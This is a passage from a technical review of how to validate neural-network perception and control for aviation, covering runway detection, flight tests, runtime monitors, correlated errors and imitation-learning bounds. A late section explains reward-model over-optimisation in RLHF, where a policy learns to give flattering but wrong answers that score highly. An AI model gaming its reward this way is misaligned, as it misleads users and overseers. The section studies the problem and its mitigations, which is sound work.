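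A developer who tested only on random frames would have seen a median error of 1.6 pixels. Some of those frames were taken within a fraction of a second of a training image. On unfamiliar runways, the median error was eleven times as large and the 95th percentile seventeen times. The predicted uncertainties grew far too little to reflect these larger errors. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised some aspects of the training runways.

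The system was still in design and no test set had been collected, so the paper uses the validation images to illustrate a generalisation bound. It assumes that the errors are Gaussian and that a test set of one million images would give the same results. The average error, measured in predicted standard deviations, would then be within about 0.03 of the measured average, with only a 10⁻⁷ probability that the bounds fail. The calculation leaves out one runway because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. The guarantee is very precise, but it does not cover this runway, the most worrying known case.

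Collecting a million images at six frames a second would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, or about 1,850 approaches of 90 seconds each. Annotating them would take 20 people about six weeks. Errors in the training approaches stayed correlated for about three seconds, so the million images would provide roughly as much information as 50,000 independent ones.

For a claim about new airports, the relevant sample size is the number of airports, not 50,000. If a system worked at all 14 airports chosen at random and kept out of training, the developers could claim with 95% confidence only that it fails at no more than 19% of similar airports.

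### Flight tests in Florida

On 31 March 2021, the team demonstrated a prototype to FAA staff in a small Cessna, making eighteen approaches over two flights. Some of the runways had appeared in training, but the two at Vero Beach had not.

On the first flight, the aircraft made four approaches to one of the unfamiliar runways. The system worked well on two. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the intended one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance, which is a safe way to fail when a pilot can see the runway. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river where two bridges looked like the ends of a runway.

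The second flight took place around sunset. The system performed well on all three approaches to the other unfamiliar runway, despite severe glare. On the first approach, it slightly underestimated distance and height because the database had the wrong runway width. As the light faded, the system took longer to find runways, and FAA pilots noted that in the evening it failed to detect a runway they could see. The last landing was in light well below the specified limits, and the system did not engage.

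These flights revealed failures that a table of pixel errors would not, including those involving the parallel runway and the faulty database entry. However, there were too few flights to support a claim of low failure probability. Even eighteen independent approaches without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, only that the failure rate per approach is at most 23%. The team also had to compare the system's output with satellite positions, to which it assigned an uncertainty of 10 m, so the flights could not have verified a 5 m error limit.

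### More airports and more image sources

Public landing data have since become much more varied. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) contains mostly synthetic runway images, with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. Its successor, *LARD 2.0*, contains about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at 260 busy airports. It puts about half of the airports in the test set, so no test runway appears in training. If a system worked at all of 130 such airports, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar airports where it fails would be about 2.3%, compared with 19% for 14 airports.

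The word "similar" is an important restriction here. *LARD 2.0* started with the 300 busiest airports and removed those with poor satellite pictures. It also discarded images in which runway markings were badly degraded or missing. Many of these defects were faults in the satellite data, but the same filter could remove runways whose paint has worn off, and an aircraft may have to land on those.

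The images come from three satellite map services and two flight simulators. The team trained detectors on one, four or all five of these sources and tested each detector on all five. A detector trained only on the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps, which both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, did reasonably well on images from the other service but less well on three-dimensional scenes. Training on all five sources gave the best average result.

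A test on one simulator can therefore miss a failure that a second simulator reveals. Agreement across all five sources is better evidence, but not about performance with a real camera, because all five show synthetic scenes in good weather. In the Daedalean study, errors on synthetic images were about half as large as those on random real frames. The spacecraft margins calibrated on synthetic images missed most of their coverage targets on real photographs.

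*LARD 2.0* also tests detectors just outside the domain. It labels a runway as near the boundary if some angle or distance is outside the normal range but within twice the limit. A detector trained only on runways inside the domain found 4,632 of 8,178 near-boundary runways, while one also trained on near-boundary runways found 7,808. A model does not suddenly stop working at the domain's limits, so testing slightly beyond each limit shows how much margin there is if an aircraft strays.

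The results above are for detection. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, reports a comparison for regression. A small network estimates an aircraft's sideways offset and heading on the runway after touchdown. All the images show one simulated runway at Grant County International Airport, with about 6,600 test images for each light condition. The figures are squared errors for the two outputs combined.

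| Trained on | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The afternoon model did as well under cloud as in the afternoon, but its error was 21 times as large at night. Only a test could establish which of these changes in conditions mattered. Training on all four conditions greatly reduced the error, and the resulting model did better at night than the one trained only on night images. But its average error over the four test sets is about 6.4, less than half the error an operator flying only at night would get.

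### Limits for subgroups

One remedy for misleading averages is to set a separate limit for each important condition, as the glucose rule does for low, normal and high readings. Dalla Corte proposes a separate limit for critical bins, which are groups of examples from difficult conditions, and allows them a higher exceedance rate than the data as a whole. A rare condition contributes little to the average, so the overall limit can be strict even when the limit for that condition is looser, but crews who land in that condition get only the looser protection.

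Small groups make such a limit hard to verify. For example, a bin with a limit of 7.5% might contain 96 examples with 5 exceedances. The measured rate is 5.2%, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is about 10.6%, so the data are also compatible with a rate well above the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 7.5%, a bin of 96 could contain at most 2 exceedances. At a measured rate of 5.2%, the developers would need about 400 examples to show this.

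This assumes that the examples are independent, but the helicopter system takes five samples a second, so 96 examples could come from less than 20 seconds of one flight.

The number of bins also grows quickly. Four conditions with four levels each give 256 combinations. Even with no exceedances, each combination would need 39 independent examples to support the 7.5% limit. That is about 10,000 examples in total, spread evenly over combinations that may hardly ever occur. Developers therefore have to choose which bins matter, preferably before they see the errors, because otherwise they can draw the boundaries so that every bin passes. They also cannot form a bin for a condition that nobody recorded. If the data do not include whether the runway was wet, a high error rate on wet runways will be spread over all the bins and go unnoticed.

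### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor can be designed to detect inputs for which the test results do not hold. Some checks need no machine learning. For example, Balduzzi and colleagues propose using satellite navigation to check that the aircraft is within the specified distances and angles, and rejecting pictures whose brightness, contrast or sharpness is outside the expected range. Such checks enforce the written limits of the domain, but they may accept a picture that is within those limits and still unlike anything in the training data.

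For those pictures, the Daedalean team's system adds the uncertainty that each of the four networks predicts to the amount by which they disagree, and rejects the input if the sum is above a threshold. The team tested this on valid runway crops and on crops without a runway that the first network had wrongly selected during flights.

| Threshold (relative to the 99th percentile in training) | Recall | Precision |
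|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% |

Recall here must be the share of valid inputs that the detector accepts, not the share of unfamiliar inputs that it rejects, because it rises as the detector becomes more permissive. Precision is then the share of accepted inputs that are valid. At the chosen threshold, the detector rejects 3.6% of valid inputs, and 1.4% of the inputs it accepts contain no runway.

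The miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that are accepted, depends on the ratio of valid crops to false ones. Balduzzi and colleagues do not state the number of false crops. If there were equal numbers of each, the miss rate would be about 1.4%. If there were ten times as many valid crops as false ones, it would be about 14%.

ODIN is another method suggested for the network that finds the runway. Liang, Li and Srikant reported in 2018 that, when accepting 95% of familiar photographs, ODIN missed 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for a simpler method. The experiment mixed two public photograph collections, so the result may not carry over to runways.

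A detector that misses 14% of hazy pictures could still be useful. If 10% of pictures in service are hazy, the missed ones make up 1.4% of all pictures. If the model exceeds its limit on 20% of those, they add about 0.3 percentage points to the overall exceedance rate, which falls from 2.1% without the detector to about 0.4% with it. But a detector based on the model's own uncertainty is most likely to miss the pictures on which the model is confidently wrong. In the worst case, the model exceeds its limit on every missed picture, and the overall rate is about 1.5%. Developers therefore need to measure how often an error is both large and undetected, because multiplying the two separate rates can give a figure that is much too low.

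The detector also has to reject most hazy pictures to achieve this, which leaves the crew without guidance on many hazy approaches. The Daedalean detector had a milder form of this problem. The valid pictures it wrongly rejected showed runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see.

The design by Paul and colleagues has three cameras, each with its own input filter and network, and raises an alarm if the three outputs disagree for ten cycles in a row. Networks trained on similar data can fail together, so all three could agree on a wrong offset at night.

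Measured miss rates are subject to distribution shift. The Daedalean figures come from image crops without a runway and provide little evidence about miss rates in fog or snow, or with a dirty lens. A team can add examples of these conditions, but not of conditions it hasn't thought of. The Florida flights included glare, dusk and a river that looked like a runway, and could have provided an independent check, but the detector was unfinished and the team had switched it off.

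## Experiments on systems that act on the predictions

Most of the tests described so far score each prediction separately, on inputs fixed in advance. On a moving aircraft, a filter combines many predictions, a controller uses the result to steer, and the steering determines which images the camera captures next. Two systems can therefore have the same error rate per prediction but very different failure rates.

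### Twelve images of one sign

Pai's braking system fails to confirm a No Entry sign if the network misses it in 7 or more of 12 images. With a 10% miss rate and independent misses, this happens on about 5 signs in 100,000. If the miss rate is still 10% but the network either detects a given sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the vote does not reduce the failure rate, and the system fails on one sign in ten.

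Real signs probably fall in between, with glare or faded paint making some harder to detect than others. In each row below, the network misses 10% of images overall, and misses are independent once the sign's difficulty is fixed.

| How the misses are spread | Correlation between two images of a sign | Signs not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every sign | 0 | 0.005% |
| 20% on one sign in four, 6.7% on the rest | 0.04 | 0.1% |
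| 50% on one sign in ten, 5.6% on the rest | 0.2 | 3.9% |
| 100% on one sign in ten, none on the rest | 1 | 10% |

The objective is 0.02%. A correlation of 0.04 would be hard to notice in the data, but it already puts the system at five times the objective. A test on shuffled single images can't distinguish the four rows.

Pai argues that assuming independence is acceptable because he uses the assumption only to set requirements. The finished system must then meet both the per-sign objective and the 10% per-image limit on realistic, correlated sequences.

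This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the 10% limit gives little protection on its own, since a network from any row of the table would meet it. The protection has to come from the test on whole sequences, which needs about 23,000 independent encounters with a sign and no failures to demonstrate the objective with 99% confidence. Pai already asks for 26,393 independent images, which have to come from different encounters, so a team that kept all 12 images from each encounter could run both tests on the same recordings. However, even a network with fully independent misses would have only about a one-in-four chance of getting through all 26,393 encounters without a failure, so the team would need a larger sample or a better network.

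### Filters and persistent errors

Regression models have the same problem when a filter smooths their outputs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, compares generalisation guarantees with the assumptions behind filters. A guarantee limits the average size of the error. It does not imply any of the assumptions in the usual analysis of a filter, which are that errors average to zero, that their covariances are known, and that errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

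Suppose the runway model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 m, and a filter averages 12 estimates. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.29 m. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.52 m, and averaging more frames would not bring it below 0.45 m. A filter designed for independent errors would report 0.29 m in both cases, and any component that relied on this figure when the errors were correlated would give the camera's estimates too much weight.

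Cima and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a large error. The learned function may have an isolated flaw, where changing a single pixel might correct the output. The error will then probably disappear in the next frame, because that frame is slightly different. Alternatively, the aircraft may be in conditions where training data were scarce or the task is intrinsically harder, and then the next frame will probably be wrong too. They recommend measuring average errors separately over parts of the operating space to find such conditions.

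### The same errors, spread out or together

A controller also acts as a filter, because an aircraft takes time to respond to steering. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives equations for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s. The steering angle is

$$\varphi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

where $p$ is the estimated offset from the centreline and θ the estimated heading error. For a rough calculation, assume that $p$ is in metres and the angles are in degrees, that the wheelbase is 5 m, and that the camera supplies ten estimates a second.

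The lapsing model is exactly right on 96% of pictures and 5 m off on the rest, so 72 of its 1,800 estimates in a three-minute run are wrong. If these errors are all to the same side and evenly spaced, the aircraft runs about 0.2 m off the centreline, because each wrong estimate turns the nose wheel for only a tenth of a second. If they are all to the same side but come one after another, the aircraft drifts about 3.2 m off. Asaadi and colleagues' limit for their taxiing aircraft was 2 m, so the first run passes and the second fails, although both have the same number and size of errors. If the error persisted, the aircraft would settle 5 m from the centreline, where the estimate is zero and the controller has nothing to correct.

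This calculation assumes the errors are fixed in advance. In a real run, an aircraft 3 m off the centreline gets different pictures, and the network may be less accurate on those.

### How errors compound

The standard analysis of this kind of feedback comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert, such as a driver, from recordings of what the expert saw and did. The recordings cover only situations that the expert got into. After one mistake, the program may be in a situation unlike any in the recordings, where it is likely to make another mistake.

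*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a learner can perform than the expert it imitates. Suppose the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations the expert encounters, and each step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

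*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally why the bound grows with the square of $T$. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the learner never recovers, it errs on all $T-t+1$ steps from $t$ onwards. For a two-minute operation with ten steps a second, $T$ is 1,200. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the learner makes an average of 0.12 mistakes per operation if mistakes have no lasting effect. If it never recovers from the first one, it spends an average of 69 steps in error, which is almost 600 times as many but still below the bound of 144.

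*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of steps, so this growth is not just a weakness of the proof. The paper also gives a much better bound for tasks where recovery is possible. If a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the learner's extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u$ = 5, this bound is 0.6 in the example.

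In this second bound, however, ε is the error rate in situations that the learner's own actions lead to. Developers can't measure it on the expert's recordings, however many they hold out. They have to run the learner to measure it. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, runs the learner during training. It collects the expert's correct action for each situation the learner reached, adds these to the training data, retrains, and repeats. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. For an aircraft, the early rounds would have to take place in a simulator or with a safety pilot, because the learner has to be allowed to make mistakes while it is still poor.

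### Steering angles are harder to copy than moves in a game

Both bounds count any difference from the expert's action as a mistake. This works when the system chooses between a few actions, but a regression model that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly, so its ε would be close to 1 and the bounds would be vacuous.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for some tasks, every smooth, deterministic learner has an error in use that exceeds the error achievable on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even when the system is stable both with and without the expert in control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly. For scale, a deviation of 0.01 mm that grows by 1% per step reaches 1.5 m after 1,200 steps.

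The proof uses two systems that are indistinguishable in the expert's data. An action that keeps one stable destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but then the learner would not be imitating the expert. In the paper's simulation of such a system, doing nothing and steering at random both gave larger errors than the learned controllers at first, but eventually outperformed all of them.

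There are several ways out:

- The expert's data can be more varied. If they are spread widely enough around the usual path, ordinary copying has only limited compounding. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also studies deliberate exploration during data collection.
- The learner can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, known as action chunking. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, sequences of four or eight actions reduced the error.
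- Developers may know the system's dynamics. The result assumes that the learner does not, whereas an aircraft manufacturer usually has a good model of how its aircraft responds.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more optimistic result, showing that a different training loss can keep the error from depending on the number of steps. But Simchowitz and colleagues point out that its analysis requires a kind of closeness to the expert that deterministic controllers with continuous actions cannot achieve. They also prove that if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from observing the expert can avoid exponential growth in error.

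### When a bounded perception error stays bounded

The centreline system avoids part of this problem because its network estimates only the aircraft's position and heading, and a conventional controller does the steering. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) shows when such a design is safe for systems with known, linear dynamics.

Their argument combines two inequalities. Reduced to a single position, the first concerns the network:

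$$\text{perception error} \le R_0 + S \times \text{distance from the training data}$$

$R_0$ is the largest error at the training positions, and $S$ limits how fast the error grows away from them. The second concerns the controller:

$$\text{distance from the training data} \le d_0 + g \times \text{perception error}$$

Here $d_0$ is how far the aircraft would stray with perfect perception, and $g$ is the controller's sensitivity, the largest deviation that a perception error of one metre can cause. Each inequality depends on the other, because a larger error takes the aircraft further from familiar positions, where the error is larger still. Substituting the second into the first gives

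$$\text{perception error} \le \frac{R_0 + S d_0}{1 - S g}$$

provided that $Sg$ is less than 1 and the aircraft stays in the region where $S$ is valid.

Suppose $R_0$ is 0.3 m, $d_0$ is 0.5 m and $g$ is 2. With $S$ = 0.2, the perception error is at most 0.67 m and the aircraft stays within 1.8 m of the training positions. With $S$ = 0.4, the limits are 2.5 m and 5.5 m. With $S$ = 0.5, there is no limit. Three networks with these values of $S$ could have identical errors on the training positions and on any test set recorded there.

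Dean and colleagues also show that the condition can't be loosened for a certain class of systems. In these systems, whenever $Sg$ reaches 1, there is a perception error with slope $S$ that causes instability.

Experiments tested the idea on a simulated vehicle following a fixed path, using dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA, and on a simpler task with a moving white circle. One perception model, a convolutional network, needed about 30,000 training points. Over 200 runs per setting, controllers designed to satisfy the condition kept the vehicle near the training data. Standard controllers, which treated the network as an ordinary noisy sensor, drove it away from the data until both perception and control failed. Both kinds of controller used the same network, so the difference in outcome came entirely from the controller.

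Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) reach a compatible conclusion in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*. They prove that an estimator tuned for the lowest mean squared error under the training noise tends to do badly when the noise in use is different. A team that selects its design on test error alone may therefore select one that is sensitive to such changes.

The guarantee's main weakness is $S$, a worst-case figure that Dean and colleagues estimate by sampling densely around each training position. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) notes that the number of samples needed for guarantees of this kind grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. That is manageable for offset and heading. But the theory treats the picture as a fixed function of the vehicle's state, so fog or a shadow would have to count as part of the state or as a limited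 disturbance. Dean and colleagues also note that data collected under one controller may not represent the images the network will receive under another, so retuning the controller can invalidate an earlier test of the network.

### Simulated taxi runs

Several groups have tested complete centreline-tracking systems in the flight simulator X-Plane. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched automatically for conditions in which an experimental Boeing system strayed far from the centreline. They found such conditions, and in some runs the aircraft left the runway entirely. They sorted the failures into types, confirmed the causes with targeted tests, and used what they had found to retrain the network. Retraining eliminated several failure types and improved overall performance. A search like this is good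 at finding failures, but it does not measure how often they would occur in service.

NASA researchers examined a similar system using the SYSAI framework. SYSAI fits a statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to choose the next one, concentrating on runs near the boundary between success and failure. In He, Schumann and Yu's *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, a run succeeds if the aircraft stays within a chosen distance of the centreline throughout. SYSAI varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, in clear weather at 9 a.m.

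| Limit on distance from the centreline | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 30 ft (9 m) | Almost none |
| 40 ft (12 m) | About half |
| 50 ft (15 m) | All |

All three rows used the same network, controller and weather, so changing the definition of failure by 6 m takes the system from almost always failing to never failing. Some of the excursion may come from the starting positions, which were deliberately off the centreline. SYSAI also chose those positions to be informative, so "about half" is not an estimate of the success rate in service. Starts to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than starts to the right, which an average over all starts would hide.

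With the limit at 40 ft, performance was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier, the pictures were darker than those used in training. In the afternoon, the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway in front of the camera. He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* suggests allowing the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., but it also reports that performance drops after 2 p.m., so the rule seems to allow half an hour too much. A rule based on the clock would also need adjusting for the season and the direction of the runway, because the light and the shadow depend on the sun's position.

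The later paper also compares two networks. The first was good overall but slightly biased on one side of the centreline. The second did better on that side but made large errors far from the centreline on the other. Both performed satisfactorily in complete runs because the controller tolerated their errors. An assessment based on predictions alone would have exaggerated the difference between them.

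He and Schumann then simulated dirt on the lens by blacking out a small square of the image. Most positions had little effect on the first network, but a few made it fail. For the earlier study's network, the risky areas were near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The second network was worse on average but less sensitive to where the dirt was. The proposed system therefore switches to the second network when dirt appears in one of the first network's weak areas, which would be impossible if the developer had kept only the network with the lower average error.

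Their monitor checks how long a deviation in the network's output lasts as well as how large it is. It ignores brief jumps and raises an alarm when a deviation persists, for example when the aircraft is near the right edge and has pointed further right for more than 10 seconds. This matches how the aircraft responds much better than a limit on single predictions does. Cima and colleagues point out that a runway may not be a good place to stop, so stopping in response to an alarm may itself be unsafe.

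Simulation time limits what these experiments can prove. Each run takes about three minutes, because the simulator works in real time. To show with 99% confidence that at most one run in 100,000 fails, a team would need about 460,000 runs without a failure, or more than two and a half years on one computer. A hundred computers could finish in under ten days, but the simulator's accuracy would then probably be a larger source of uncertainty than the limited number of runs.

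### Replacing the camera with a simpler model

Other studies replace the camera and network with a simpler model so they can calculate the behaviour of the whole loop. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) represents Boeing's taxiing system as a Markov chain, in which the aircraft moves between a small number of states with fixed probabilities. A computer can then work out the exact probability of reaching a failure state in that model.

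The states are coarse. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides offsets between −8 m and 8 m into five bands of 3.2 m and headings between −35° and 35° into three. The network only has to predict the correct band, so the task becomes classification instead of regression. An estimate of 1.5 m to the right when the aircraft is 1.5 m to the left counts as correct, because both offsets lie in the middle band. An estimate of 1.7 m when the true offset is 1.5 m counts as wrong, because the two lie in different bands. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses the same numbers of bands and applies conformal prediction to the network's output.

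A Markov chain can also reintroduce the assumption that caused trouble in the braking example, that errors are independent. Unless the chain has extra states for conditions such as light or dirt, the probability of a wrong estimate depends only on the aircraft's current position, not on whether the last estimate was wrong. The calculation then accounts for feedback through the aircraft's position but treats errors at any given position as independent. If a shadow causes a series of errors, the calculated failure probability can be far too low.

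*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the images and learns a random model of what the camera would show in each state. It tests this model on two tasks, taxiing and emergency braking, by checking whether the perception network's estimates are similar on generated and held-out real images. This comparison is more relevant than visual quality, because a generated image that looks slightly wrong does no harm if the network makes the same errors on it as on the real one. However, the comparison is statistical and covers only the conditions in the held-out images. The paper runs its full verification only on braking, which it treats as the task that earlier methods have left open. In that task, the controller acts on the estimated distance 20 times a second.

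### PAC-Bayes control

Another approach is to score whole runs, as a held-out test can score whole landings. The loss for a run can be 1 if the aircraft goes beyond its limit at any time and 0 otherwise. This loss already includes the effects of correlated errors and of errors that lead to further errors.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar developed this idea under the name PAC-Bayes control, for robots that must work in new environments. Each training example is an environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles or, in the taxiing case, a runway with a given light, weather and starting position. The developers choose a prior distribution over controllers, train a posterior on $N$ environments, and apply the usual PAC-Bayes inequality, with $N$ in place of the number of images and the cost of a run in place of the loss. This gives an upper bound on the average cost in new environments.

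Suppose the posterior's controllers fail in 2% of 1,000 training environments, the divergence from the prior is 20, and δ is 0.01. The inequality adds about 12 percentage points, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. With 10,000 environments, it would be about 6%. If the developers instead tested the finished controller in 1,000 new environments and it failed in 20, the exact binomial upper limit would be about 3.3%. As with ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds, the method is most attractive when there are too few environments to set any aside for testing.

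However, developers cannot tell from the bound whether perception or control caused the failures, and they need a new bound if they change either one. The bound still assumes that the training environments are independent draws from the same distribution as the ones in service, so 10,000 simulated runs on one runway provide very little evidence about other runways or real ones.

### Optimising against a regression model

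In the taxiing system, inputs shift as a side effect of control. The shift is worse when someone uses a regression model to choose the best of many options, because the search tends to select options whose performance the model overestimates. Suppose an engineer uses a surrogate model to compare 1,000 flap and brake settings that all have the same true braking distance, and the model's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 m. For the setting with the shortest predicted distance, the true distance will be about 32 m longer than predicted, on average. Selecting that setting does not change the surrogate's average error over all 1,000 settings.

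Reward models are the best-studied case. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer from an AI system, and developers usually train it on pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the AI system, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model can be very accurate on its test data and still lead to a bad policy, because the policy's answers differ from those in the test data.

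A small example shows how. Suppose there are three kinds of answer to a question:

| Answer | Share of the data | True rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.95% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mediocre | 49.95% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flattering but wrong | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's mean absolute error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises the predicted rating will always give the flattering answer. That answer has a true rating of 0, while the best available answer has a true rating of 0.8. The policy's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy, is therefore 0.8.

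Weaker optimisation has a more gradual effect. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the system draws $n$ answers from the original distribution and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating.

| Answers drawn | Average predicted rating | Average true rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

A little optimisation raises the true rating, and the predicted rating is almost right. With more optimisation, the predicted rating keeps rising while the true rating falls sharply, because a large enough sample will usually contain an answer whose predicted rating is much too high.

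### When low error does guarantee low regret

Fluri and colleagues (2024) analysed this mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They proved that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but also that for any fixed expected error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with high regret.

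In the one-question example, both halves follow from a short argument. Let ε be the mean absolute error and $m$ the share of the data taken up by the rarest answer. An error of size $a$ on any answer contributes at least $ma$ to the average, so no single error can exceed $\varepsilon/m$. In the worst case, the reward model overrates the answer that the policy chooses by this amount and underrates the best answer by the same amount, so

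$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{m}$$

With $m$ = 0.001, a mean error of 0.00005 would guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. The actual error of 0.001 gives a limit of 2, which is vacuous because ratings run from 0 to 1. Whatever the value of ε, the limit becomes useless if an answer is rare enough.

For language models, $m$ is so small that no achievable test error would be low enough. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 fragments, so the rarest can have a share of at most $10^{-470}$.

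A more practical condition is to restrict the policy instead, so that it makes no answer more than $W$ times as common as it was in the data. Its regret compared with the best policy under the same restriction is then at most $2W\varepsilon$. With $W = 10$ in the example, the policy could give the flattering answer at most 1% of the time, so its regret would be at most 0.02. $W$ is the same largest weight that bounds the exceedance rate under a known shift in conditions.

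Developers usually apply a softer restriction, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one. The penalty limits an average, so one rare answer can still become much more likely. In the example, a divergence of about 2.8 is enough to raise the probability of the flattering answer from 0.1% to 50%. Fluri and colleagues showed that the mismatch can persist under such penalties, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also describes the penalty alone as inadequate in practice.

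### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold-standard model. Under both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, optimising against the proxy eventually lowered the gold-standard score.

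One response is to collect new ratings for the answers the policy now gives, retrain the reward model, and continue, much as DAgger does with an expert's actions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this, again with a gold-standard model. Over-optimisation decreased with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and no variant eliminated the problem. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust, although it left less room for optimisation.

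Another response is to build caution into the training objective. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes the problem to distribution shift and uncertainty about the reward, and trains the policy against an adversarially chosen reward model. An answer that scores well only because the data contain little evidence about it then loses its advantage. This is like choosing a brake setting from the unfavourable end of a prediction interval.

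In both experiments with a gold-standard model, the gold standard is itself a learned model. This limits their use in a safety claim, because they show how a proxy departs from another model and do not directly show how it departs from human judgement. They are still good evidence about the mechanism, since the researchers could measure the "true" score at every stage.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) observes that reward models are usually tested by their accuracy on a fixed set of preferences, and questions whether this accuracy predicts how good the resulting policy will be. Some alternative measures give bounds on regret, but they require access to the true reward, which developers lack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating the final system directly, with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. The human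 judgements have to be about the trained policy's own answers.

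## Records from systems in operation

Records from a system in service reflect the weather it actually flies in, so nobody has to estimate how often it will meet haze. They cover the complete installed system, including dirty lenses, late data and wrong runway widths in the database. They also cover how pilots use the system, which may include switching it off when they distrust it or relying on it in conditions its developers never intended. A test includes these faults and uses only if the testers thought of them.

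The drawback is how long it takes to accumulate enough flight hours. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year with a system that runs throughout the flight and never fails. At 99% confidence, demonstrating the objective for a minor failure condition (10⁻³ per flight hour) would take under a week, and demonstrating the one for a major condition (10⁻⁵) would take about a year and a half. The hazardous objective (10⁻⁷) would take about 150 years and the catastrophic one (10⁻⁹) about 15,000 years.

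### Two arguments from 1993

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish failure rates this low for any software. Direct testing takes far too long. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the times between failures as programmers remove faults, don't avoid the problem, and neither does running several separately written programs and taking a vote. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. But confirming that joint failures are so rare would take about as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

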